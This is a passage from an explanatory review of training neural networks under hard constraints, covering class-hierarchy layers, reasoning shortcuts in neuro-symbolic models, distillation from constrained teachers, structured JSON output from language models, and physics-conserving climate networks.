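The plots of the raw output agree with these figures. When the rectangles are separate, the raw parent score is high only in the large one, and the rule alone adds the small one to the parent class. When they are nested, the raw parent score is high across the whole class. Four hidden units can easily represent one rectangle but struggle to represent two separate ones, so the network came to rely on the rule where it made the task easier. The 85 percent may overstate how many points the raw output would misclassify, since a point with scores of 0.98 and 0.97 also counts as delegation.

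Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz did not evaluate the trained network without its layer. For separate rectangles, removing the layer would predictably leave only the raw output, which excludes the whole small rectangle from the parent class. An identical network trained without the layer fitted the two separate rectangles poorly, but its training rewarded covering both. The network trained with the layer therefore probably depends on it, because the rule computes part of the answer.

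In a longer paper, *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) extend the layer to rules with exceptions, such as "an image of the abdomen that shows neither the middle nor the upper part shows the lower part". In their plots, the network again does not learn a class when the rule can compute it from the others. They describe the layer and the network as "tightly integrated" and argue that anyone who changes the layer should also change how the network is trained.

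### Adding the hierarchy after training

The 2021 paper also includes a late-addition test on eight data sets about the functions of genes, with about 500 classes each. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the true classes with fewer false ones. The averages over the eight data sets are:

| Training | Average area |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, rule added afterwards | 0.244 |
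| Rule on during training, ordinary loss | 0.242 |
| Rule on during training, corrected loss | 0.264 |

Applying the rule during training did not help by itself. With the ordinary loss, it beat adding the rule after training on only two of the eight data sets, while the corrected loss gave the best result on all eight. This seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, where the rule helped on seven of the eight data sets even with the ordinary loss. But that comparison added a different rule after training, which lowered the child's score to the parent's level instead of raising the parent's score to the child's. The 2021 comparison is the better test because it uses the same rule throughout.

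The benefit of training with the rule also depends on the data. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz moved the small rectangle into the large one in nine steps. The network that had the rule applied only after training did poorly while the rectangles were apart, but well once about two thirds of the small one lay inside the large one. The network trained with the rule and the corrected loss did well at every step.

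### Correct labels from swapped bits

In a class hierarchy, the training data contain the correct answer for every class. In many other systems, a network reads symbols from an image and a fixed rule computes a label from them, but the training data contain the correct answer only for the label. Researchers call the symbols "concepts" and the whole system a "neuro-symbolic predictor."

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two handwritten bits. The rule is XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The table shows its labels under XOR and after someone replaces XOR with AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

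| True bits | Network's reading | XOR: correct label | XOR: label from the reading | AND: correct label | AND: label from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the fixed rule is XOR, the network gets every label right even though it gets every bit wrong. The same network would label two of the four inputs correctly if the rule were AND.

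Training on XOR labels cannot correct the swap. If the network gives the two bits probabilities p and q of being 1, the label is 1 with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q leaves this expression unchanged. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.74, and so do 0.1 and 0.8. The true reading and the swapped one therefore always have the same loss. The random starting weights determine which one the network learns, as in van Krieken and colleagues' experiment with pairs of 0 and 1.

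A penalty restored the missing signal for masks and projections, but it can't here, because the swapped bits and the label agree with the rule perfectly and the semantic loss is also zero. Meeting the requirement through a rule is therefore no evidence that the network represents what the rule is about. Removing the rule doesn't test this either, because it leaves no label to score. Testing it requires checking the symbols themselves, or running the network with a different rule or on different data.

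### Counting the readings that fit

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as an incorrect reading that fits the training labels as well as any other. They count shortcuts by checking every way of translating true symbols into read symbols and keeping those that give the correct label for each combination in the training data.

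If one network reads all the bits jointly and every combination appears in training, it can read each combination as any combination with the same label. With two-bit XOR, each label has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 possible readings, only one of which is correct. With three-bit XOR, each label has four combinations, so only one of 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 possible readings is correct.

The number of possible readings depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the loss and the architecture. Architecture makes a large difference in these small tasks. If the same network reads each bit separately, two-bit XOR allows only the true reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1. Three-bit XOR allows only the true reading, because the XOR of three equal bits is the bit itself.

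The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a general version of this check for a network that reads each symbol separately. A rule passes if, whenever its input symbols are all identical, the label determines which symbol they are. XOR fails because two equal bits always have an XOR of 0. AND passes, and so does addition, because the sum of two equal digits is twice the digit. If a rule over k symbols passes, the share of misread symbols is at most proportional to the k-th root of the share of wrong labels. This guarantee is loose, since with two symbols, one wrong label in 10,000 still allows misreadings on the order of one in 100.

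The 2023 experiments covered three methods. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the readings that produce the correct label, and the semantic loss penalises readings that do not produce it. Logic tensor networks use a penalty based on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Marconato and colleagues proved that the three methods share the same shortcuts when the symbols determine the label. They trained each method until they had 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. The table gives the share of those runs that had a shortcut.

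| Task and network | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR, bits read jointly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits, read jointly | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Either task, symbols read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training data contained every combination of symbols, so collecting more of it would not have helped.

### Digit sums with missing pairs

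Reading each symbol separately is no longer enough when some combinations are missing. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the network again learns from sums of two handwritten digits, but the even digits appear only in 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. The check with identical symbols does not help here because no digit is paired with itself.

Let t be the network's reading of 4. The four sums then force it to read 6 as 10 − t, 8 as 12 − t, 0 as t − 4 and 2 as t − 2. Any t from 4 to 9 keeps all the readings between 0 and 9, so there are six possible sets of readings (the paper counts seven). If t is 5, the network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, which gets all five digits wrong but still makes all four sums right. The same is true of every other t except 4. The odd digits have a separate set of sums with the same freedom.

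Such a network fails on new pairings of digits. If t is 5 and the network classifies the odd digits correctly, every sum of an even and an odd digit is off by one, even though the rule is the same and all the digits appeared in training.

On this task, Marconato and colleagues trained networks that read each digit separately, and tried several remedies. One was to provide the correct readings for the digits 4 and 9. Another was an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. A third was reconstruction, which requires the network to redraw the image from its reading. Each cell gives the F1 score for the labels and then for the digits, from 0 to 100.

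| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85; 0.1 | 99; 0.2 | 98; 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 80; 0.1 | 100; 0.1 | 76; 0.0 |
| Two digits labelled | 85; 0.1 | 99; 22 | 98; 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 98; 0.1 | 99; 0.1 | 82; 54 |
| Two digits labelled and entropy term | 92; 88 | 99; 42 | 98; 99 |
| All three | 95; 96 | 100; 47 | 98; 99 |

The digit scores in the first row are close to zero because every wrong t misreads every even digit, and likewise for the odd digits. In theory, labelling two digits should solve the problem, since fixing the reading of 4 fixes all the other even digits and fixing 9 does the same for the odd ones. In practice, it hardly helped two of the three methods without the entropy term, so training may not find the right reading even when only one fits all the data. The semantic loss gained less from combining the labelled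 digits with the entropy term, probably because a separate network predicts the label there and can be accurate however the digits are read.

Reconstruction alone did not help with the digits. It stops a network from merging two symbols into one but not from swapping them. In three-bit XOR with joint reading, it reduces the 65,536 possible readings to 4! × 4! = 576. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and labelled concepts.

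### Training with a second rule

Changing the rule can expose a shortcut, so training on two rules at once should prevent some shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested this with the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gets all three sums right. If the rule changes from addition to multiplication, it gets only 0 × 1 right. It computes 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 = 1, and 1 × 3 as 0 × 4 = 0.

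Networks trained only on the sums had digit scores of zero with all three methods. Those trained only on the products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98. Of the remedies that needed no digit labels, training on both was the most reliable in the experiments, but it requires a second task that uses the same symbols in a different way.

### Driving decisions from road scenes

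Shortcuts also occur with real images. BDD-OIA is a data set of driving scenes. The network predicts 21 facts from a camera image, such as whether there is an obstacle, and a rule turns them into four possible actions. DeepProbLog guarantees that the actions obey the rule. When trained only on the actions, it scored 71 on the actions and 39 on the facts. When it was also trained on labels for the facts, its fact score rose to 60 and its action score fell to 68.

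Shortcuts explain only part of the low fact score. Even a network trained directly on the facts reached only 60, partly because some of the labels are poor. The difference of about 21 points between the two scores is a better estimate of how much worse the network reads the scene when it learns only through the rule.

The same paper illustrates the danger with a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still always stops when it should. But if an ambulance reused that network with an added rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency, it could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. The scenario is hypothetical, but the error has the same form as the one in the AND example.

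### Newer remedies and pretrained models

Later work has made the labelled-concept remedy much more effective. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses an architecture built around prototypes, with one labelled example for each concept, and tests it on rsbench, a set of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. DeepProbLog's concept score rises from 4 to 96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic, another synthetic task. One example can help a lot if the network already represents images of the same digit similarly, and the paper's theory assumes such clusters. Concepts such as "the road is clear" may not cluster as neatly, though the paper also reports improvements on BDD-OIA.

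Other work tries to find shortcuts before any training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rule and warns that checking for swaps of two symbols is not enough. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, swapping any two hands changes who wins, so the error would show up as a mismatch with the label. But if a network reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, the rule still gives the correct winner of every game.

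Large pretrained models can learn to recognise objects before they are combined with a rule. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) combines vision-language models, which process images and text, with a separate module that holds the given rules and is replaced when they change. If a model learned what a red light looks like before it was given the rule, the rule would not lead it to confuse red lights with pedestrians. If developers then fine-tune the model on labels computed through the rule, the loss is again the same for the true reading and any shortcut, and only the pretraining favours the true one. It is unsettled how well pretraining protects against shortcuts in that case. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues discusses foundation models under extensions and open problems, and it also lists effective remedies that need little labelling as an open problem.

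## Teaching an unconstrained model from constrained outputs

A network trained through a constraint layer often gets no signal about its own violations. Distillation supplies this signal by applying the constraint to a teacher and training an unconstrained student to imitate the teacher's outputs, all of which meet the requirement. The teacher can be a larger model or the student itself with its outputs corrected. As with penalties, every evaluation then measures the network without a constraint.

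### The gradient from a constrained teacher

Suppose the teacher gives an option probability q and the student gives it probability p. The cross-entropy is the sum of −q log p over all options, and its slope with respect to each of the student's logits is p − q. For a disallowed option, q is zero and the slope is p, so training keeps lowering that option's logit as long as the student gives it any probability.

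In the earlier example, the tokens x, y and z had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the rule disallowed z. The mask changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the student imitates its own masked output, the slopes are (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), the same as those of the support loss. This imitation trains the student only on the support loss, which training with the mask leaves out.

Projections behave the same way. In the energy form, the raw pair was 70 and 40, the corrected pair 65 and 35, and the true answer 60 and 40. Training through the projection gave a gradient of (10, −10), which left the sum at 110. Imitating the corrected pair gives (10, 10), which brings the sum to 100 but leaves the student at 65 and 35. The two gradients add up to (20, 0), the gradient of ordinary training on the true answer. So a student that copies only its own corrected outputs learns the requirement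 and nothing else about the task. When correct answers are plentiful and all valid, ordinary training already includes both gradients, and distillation is more useful on inputs without labels.

### A rule about the word "but"

*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) was an early and influential test of this idea. The main task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The rule was that the overall sentiment of a sentence of the form "A but B" should match the sentiment of B.

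"Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules" rebuilds the teacher from the student at every training step. The teacher multiplies the student's probability for each label by e^(−6(1 − r)), where r measures from 0 to 1 how well the label fits the rule, and then rescales. Suppose the rule is that a sentence containing "but" has the sentiment of the part after "but". If the student gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 for the whole sentence and 0.1 for that part, r is 0.55 for "positive" and 0.95 for "negative", and the teacher's probability of "positive" is 0.12. The correction is soft, since "positive" keeps some probability. For strict rules, the paper replaces the 6 with infinity, so any label that breaks the rule gets a probability of zero, as with a mask.

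The student's loss mixes the true label with the teacher's prediction. The weight on the teacher's prediction starts near zero, because the teacher is poor early in training, and reaches 0.4 after ten passes through the data. Both the student and the final teacher, which is the student with the rule applied once more, are usable after training.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 87.2 percent, the student 88.8 and the teacher 89.3. Adding the rule to the ordinary network after training raised its accuracy to only 87.9 percent. Taken at face value, these results show that the student had learned the rule and no longer needed it.

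Hu and colleagues also report the scores needed for a removal test. A network trained directly through the rule correction scored 88.3 percent with the correction and 85.1 percent without it, while the ordinary network scored 87.2 percent. The drop below the ordinary network is consistent with dependence on the correction. The distilled student, trained with the same rule, scored higher than the ordinary network even without the correction.

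### One hundred random seeds

*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) reran the published code with the same settings and 100 random seeds. The table compares the 2016 accuracies with the new averages, in percent.

| Network | Reported in 2016 | Average of 100 runs | Average of 100 runs, "but" sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
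| Ordinary training | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distilled student | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Ordinary training, rule added afterwards | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Distilled student, rule added (final teacher) | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Distillation gained more than the late rule in the 2016 figures (1.6 points against 0.7), but less in the averages (0.3 against 1.1). On the sentences the rule is about, the late rule gains more than 9 points and distillation about 2. When the rule is on at evaluation, distilling first makes no useful difference.

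Krishna and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to chance. The data set is small, and the accuracies of 100 ordinary networks that differed only in their random seed ranged from 83.5 to 87.2 percent. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, and two runs of the same method would differ by 1.6 points or more about one time in eight. Those networks trained on whole sentences only, while the ones in the table also trained on labelled phrases, so their spread may differ. Comparing single runs can exaggerate a gain or even reverse a ranking, as it did here for the two components. Anyone who relied on that comparison would have removed the rule and kept the student. The 85.1 percent in the removal test may also be unreliable, since it was reported without any measure of spread.

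Krishna and colleagues call the distillation ineffective, which is slightly too strong. Their significance test covered networks trained on whole sentences, where distillation gained 0.1 points overall. The 2-point gain on "but" sentences in their table is only about four of the roughly 210 in the test set, but an average over 100 runs can detect a difference that small. Some transfer probably took place, about a fifth of what the rule itself provides.

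They also measured how far the rule still moved each network's predictions on these sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.26 for the distilled one, so the rule still changed the distilled network's predictions almost as much as those of a network trained without it. It was 0.13 for a network that used ELMo, a pretrained model whose representation of each word depends on the rest of the sentence. With no rule, this network got 86.5 percent of the "but" sentences right, compared with 78.7 percent for the ordinary network trained on the same sentences.

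The ELMo result suggests that distillation did so little because the student's architecture could barely express the rule, however clear the teacher's signal was. The teacher applies the network a second time, to the part after "but", and the student has to match the result in one pass. The student is a simple convolutional network that keeps only the strongest response to each word pattern, wherever it occurs in the sentence, so it has little means of telling A from B. In fine-tuned ELMo, by contrast, the representations of the words in A resemble each other, and so do those of the words in B.

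The 2016 experiments came closest to a hard constraint in their second task, tagging names in text, where strict rules forbid tag sequences like those that Papay and colleagues masked. F1 was 89.55 for the ordinary network, 89.80 for the student and 91.11 for the teacher, so the student gained about a sixth as much as the teacher. Hu and colleagues explain that the teacher chooses all the tags jointly, while the student chooses them mostly one by one. F1 doesn't show how many forbidden sequences the student still produced. Krishna and colleagues did not repeat this experiment.

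### How close a language model can get

Modern language models are far more expressive, and each token they write depends on all the earlier ones. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) ask how closely training alone can bring such a model to a constrained distribution. Their target is the original model's distribution with invalid texts removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, so a valid text that was 100 times as likely as another remains so.

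A token mask produces a different distribution from discarding invalid texts. Suppose a model begins its text with A 80 percent of the time and with B 20 percent. Only a tenth of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. If the invalid texts are discarded, 71 percent of the rest begin with B. A mask still lets the model begin with A 80 percent of the time, because A has some valid continuations, and then forces it into one of them. A student trained on masked outputs would therefore learn to fall into traps such as THEREFORE-DESC, while a student trained on filtered outputs would learn to avoid them.

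Some violations remain in either case, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and training lowers a disallowed token's probability more slowly as the token becomes rare. Even small probabilities add up over a long text. If invalid tokens keep a total probability of 0.001 at each step, 39 percent of 500-token outputs will contain at least one. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that must never write the word "bad". Fine-tuning on texts without the word would probably require a huge data set to make it much rarer, because no example shows the mistake.

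They also prove a more fundamental limit, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In their construction, the original model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a text is valid if the solution is correct. The target distribution therefore contains only puzzles that have a solution. To match it, a student would have to avoid every unsolvable puzzle while it was still writing the puzzle. No efficient model that writes token by token can do this, because it would amount to solving a hard problem quickly. The theorem matters less for a format such as JSON, the notation of nested fields and values that programs use to exchange data, because a parser can check each token as the model writes it.

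The experiments used requirements that the original model rarely met. In one, Gemma-2B had to include the string "amazing" in a 30-token text, which it did by chance once in 435 attempts. In the other, GPT-2 had to give a very positive ending to a story with a negative opening, which it did once in 200 attempts. Sampling from the original model and fine-tuning the student on the valid texts soon stopped producing improvements. At one valid text in 435, 800,000 samples yield only about 1,800 training examples. Sampling from the student during training worked better, because valid texts became more common as the student improved. Starting with a prompt to meet the requirement worked better still.

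The share of valid texts rose from 0.2 to 41.6 percent in the first task and from 0.5 to 30.6 percent in the second. That is a great deal of transfer, yet more than half the outputs still broke the requirement. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a hard constraint at the end, a filter that discards invalid texts and tries again, which now takes two or three attempts instead of hundreds. They prove that the student's distance from the target has two parts:

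distance of student from target = distance of filtered student from target − log(share of valid texts)

Distances here are KL divergences. The last term is the support loss for whole texts, which fell from 6.1 to 0.9 in the "amazing" task. The formula also shows why a low violation rate is not enough. Prompting alone produced many valid texts, but they were less varied than the target's and mostly put "amazing" near the beginning.

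### Small models and valid JSON

A student trained by imitation comes much closer to obeying format rules, which a pretrained model mostly follows already. Developers usually state such a rule as a schema, which lists the fields that a piece of JSON must contain and the values they may take. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano extract data from web pages, discarded every output that did not match its schema, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the rest. The student then generated its outputs without a mask.

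The share of the student's outputs that matched the schema rose from 79.5 to 91.7 percent, close to the 93.6 percent of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. The share that parsed as JSON hardly changed (95.4 and 95.6 percent), so the student had learned to follow the particular schema. This was one training run, and the test set overlaps the training data, but the student still complied 90 percent of the time on 100 separate examples. The experiment did not include a student trained on the teacher's outputs with the invalid ones left in, so the gain may come more from practice at the task than from the filter.

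A filter for validity also lets through answers with wrong contents, and the student learns from them. When Brach and colleagues checked the teacher's answers for those 100 examples by hand, every answer matched its schema, but they had to change 32 percent of the values.

### Rewarding valid format without a mask

Distillation needs valid examples, which can be hard to obtain for complicated schemas. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried automatic generators and prompted models, but neither produced enough examples, so they turned to reinforcement learning on about 37,000 schemas. As in GrammarRL, the model writes several answers to each prompt and training compares their scores, but here the scores come from a validator.

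Without a mask, the model produces invalid answers and gets a lower reward for them. These answers are the negative examples that imitation lacks, and the lower reward discourages violations much as a correction penalty does for a robot. Tuccio and colleagues' reward can't do this, because their model samples only valid text.

One missing bracket makes an answer invalid, so a model rewarded only for completely valid answers would rarely earn a reward. Lu and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the share of the text that is correct. They also train the model to comment on the structure as it writes, and the validator ignores these comments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new schemas for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first column measures validity alone. The second adds instructions about contents, such as encoding a phrase in base64, and the third requires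 special characters in the right form.

| Training | Complex schemas | Custom formats | Special characters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |

The violation rate on complex schemas fell from 36 percent to under 10 percent. Fine-tuning reduced it much less, but it used examples that Lu and colleagues had found inadequate, so the comparison is partly between a good validator and poor data. A comparison with a model trained on masked outputs would have been fairer.

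In a shorter experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the overall score from 28.5 to 31.2. Partial credit brought it to 35.6, and the comments brought it to 44.9. Much of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model plan in the comments. A program that accepts only plain JSON would have to strip them out.

Results were mixed on a separate test of calling software tools. The larger model scored 70 after reinforcement learning and 53 after fine-tuning, but the smaller model scored 57 after reinforcement learning and 64 after fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues describe the smaller model's 57 as another success, which seems inconsistent with their own table. As the "but" rule showed, differences like these need repeated runs, and the tables don't report the spread. *RL-Struct* (2025) also reports that rewards for structure beat fine-tuning, on three tasks,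 and that its model learned valid syntax before the content of its outputs improved.

### Deployed models with and without the mask

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of structured outputs reported results for training with and without the mask. On the company's own test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4o model trained to follow such schemas complied 93 percent of the time without the mask and 100 percent with it. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40 percent, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training. Even with the mask, the output can fail to match the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit before finishing.

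By 2026, some models came closer to always following a schema given only in the prompt. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a schema in the prompt and counted the answers that matched it. GPT-5.4's answers matched it 99.3 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 97.9 percent. But only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's answers were correct in every field.

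Results are worse with stricter schemas. In August 2026, *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine models on schemas that also limited the length of texts and the form of identifiers. When an answer failed, the model was given the error message and tried again, and the rates below include those retries. Some models wrapped their JSON in a code fence, a line of punctuation before and after it that a strict parser rejects, so the third column shows the failures that remain after the fences are removed.

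| Model | Failed attempts | Failed without fences | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 44.2% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | 9.6% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 16.0% | Repeats the schema |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | 13.6% | Malformed identifier |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | 5.3% | Malformed identifier |
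| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | 4.1% | Malformed identifier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | 3.5% | Malformed identifier |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies, with a violation rate of 2 percent in one and 16 percent in the other. The studies' different requirements explain much of the gap. Most of the model's failures were texts slightly over a limit, such as answers of 417 to 500 characters where the schema allowed 400. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against looser limits, the failure rate dropped from 15.7 to 5.6 percent. The identifier failures were also near misses. One GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into 888_7th_avenue, although identifiers had to begin with a letter. A violation rate therefore depends on both the model and the requirement, and a model that has learned JSON thoroughly may still be unable to count characters.

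These figures measure how well models comply without the mask. They don't show how the models learned to comply, or whether their developers used constrained outputs as training data. The mask is still unavailable in some cases. *ExtractBench* (2026) includes a schema for résumés that models followed 62 percent of the time when it was in the prompt, but the constrained modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected it and so produced no output. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of extracting data from auction catalogues, large models did reasonably well with a schema in the prompt, but the small, compressed models that ran on local machines produced no valid JSON without the mask.

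## New inputs, changed requirements and unfamiliar states

Most of the experiments so far test a network on inputs that resemble its training data. A network can pass such a test because it has learned the requirement, or because the requirement happens to follow from patterns in that data. Telling these apart requires testing the network under conditions that differ from training. In the energy form, the inputs might change to bills from a country with much colder winters. The requirement might change if the form gains a third box for hot water. Or the network might write a wrong number in the first box and have to continue from an unfamiliar state, because that mistake never occurred in training.

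While a hard constraint is active, new inputs cannot cause violations, but the outputs may still be inaccurate. For example, GraFT produced grammatical formulas on unfamiliar datasets, though most of its translations were wrong.

### Climate networks in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to show individual clouds. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the effects of those clouds. Each network takes 304 numbers that describe a column of air and predicts 218 more, such as how fast clouds heat or moisten the air at each height. The predictions must satisfy four equations that conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation. The constrained network predicts 214 of the numbers, and a fixed layer computes the remaining four from the equations.

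The training data came from a simulated planet covered by ocean. The table shows the results on new samples from the same climate.

| Network | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| No constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Penalty for violations | 151 | 38 |
| Fixed layer | 152 | Almost 0 |

The layer removes the violations of the conservation laws but lowers accuracy by about 2 percent. The unconstrained network broke those laws more than a linear regression did, by roughly 9 watts per square metre in a typical case. This qualifies an earlier, more optimistic result from *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), which reported that an unconstrained network conserved energy "to a remarkable degree" and concluded that it had approximately learned the physical relation by itself.

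The constrained network can't be tested without the layer, because the layer computes its last four outputs. Beucler and colleagues did test adding the layer after training. They trained five networks on the other 214 outputs alone and computed the missing four afterwards. The total error was within 3 percent of that of the networks trained through the layer. But they also compared two of the computed outputs in each pair of networks, and nine of these ten were more accurate after training through the layer. In one case, training through the layer gave a squared error of 44 instead of 240. A computed output combines the errors of all the outputs used to calculate it, and only a network trained through the layer gets a training signal about the result.

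In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) tested the networks on a climate with a surface 4°C warmer everywhere. In the tropics, the unconstrained, penalised and constrained networks all made extremely large errors, and overestimated how much clouds moisten the air by up to a factor of five. The constrained network still conserved energy and water exactly.

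Four equations leave 214 of the 218 outputs free, so a network can conserve energy exactly and still make a serious mistake, such as putting too much heat at one height and too little at another.

Changing the inputs did help. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the warmer tropics gave the networks humidity values outside their training data. Beucler and colleagues replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity, which changes little as the climate warms, and rescaled the outputs in a similar way. The errors fell considerably, though some remained because clouds reach higher in a warmer climate. This improvement shows that the other networks' errors were not simply due to the warmer climate being too hard to predict.

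*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) controls for difficulty more directly. A network is trained on one season and tested on another, and its error is divided by that of a network trained on the second season. A ratio of 2 means that unfamiliarity doubled the error. Across 336 trained networks, none with a hard constraint, the ratio rose with the difference between the seasons. A simple physical model with 38 adjustable numbers had the lowest ratio, although it was the least accurate on the season it was trained on. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, came between the physical model and the other networks. Like relative humidity, this division builds in something that stays the same when the climate changes. Conservation laws also stay the same, but they do very little to determine where the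 heat goes.

### Newer models outside their training range

*FloeNet* looks like a counterexample. Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2026) there trained a network on recent sea ice and ran it in a colder, pre-industrial climate and in one where carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year. At every step, a fixed rule overwrites the predicted ice mass with the sum of predicted growth, melt and movement. The comparison network predicts the ice mass directly and does not conserve it. The table gives the average error in Arctic ice volume, in cubic kilometres.

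| Climate | *FloeNet* | Network without conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | +40 | +1,175 |
| Pre-industrial | +2,645 | +3,470 |
| Rising carbon dioxide | +1,389 | +2,616 |

*FloeNet* does better than the comparison network in all three climates, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that predicting the separate terms and conserving mass improves generalisation. The experiment does not show which of the two is responsible, because the comparison network both predicts different quantities and lacks the conservation rule. Testing a network that predicts growth, melt and movement without the overwriting would separate the two effects. *FloeNet*'s advantage is much larger in the climate it was trained on than in the other two, which is odd if the main benefit of conservation is generalisation.

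A network that obeys conservation laws can still make errors on new inputs. In *CAMulator*, Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025) describe a model of the whole atmosphere, a network with 751 million weights and fixed blocks that conserve dry air, water and energy. They ran it with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer than in 2000. It remained stable, but it was too cold near the poles in the northern winter, probably because it has no representation of melting sea ice, which the conservation laws don't cover. They did not run a version without the blocks in the warmer climates, so the effect of the constraint there is unknown.

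*An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) does include that comparison, on a much simpler problem. The network predicts the path of a point that must stay inside a cone. Training covers 10 units of time and the test continues to 16. The constrained network's squared error was 3.0 times lower than the unconstrained network's within the training range and 3.2 times lower beyond it, so the constraint improved accuracy in general but hardly affected how well the network extrapolates. Even the general improvement is uncertain, because the unconstrained network's errors varied so much between the 200 test paths that a few bad ones could account for most of the difference. The penalised network, another that learned the rule and little else, stayed inside the cone almost perfectly but was about 900 times less accurate than the unconstrained one.

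A robot's success on new maps can depend on both its policy and its filter. *SAFTER* (2026) tests several policies with their filters on, using maps with increasingly unfamiliar obstacles. When the layout changes, its own method reaches the goal more often, but it generally takes longer than methods that check only the current state. The travel times cover only successful runs, so a method that succeeds only on the easiest runs can look fast.

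### A notation with no invalid molecules

A constraint can also be built into the notation a network writes in. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, where CCO is ethanol and matching digits mark the two ends of a ring. A network that writes SMILES can leave a ring unclosed or give a carbon atom five bonds, when carbon can have only four. In a newer notation, SELFIES, every string stands for a valid molecule. The program that decodes the string is a constraint layer that repairs mistakes. If a symbol specifies more bonds than an atom has left, the program reduces or ignores that number.

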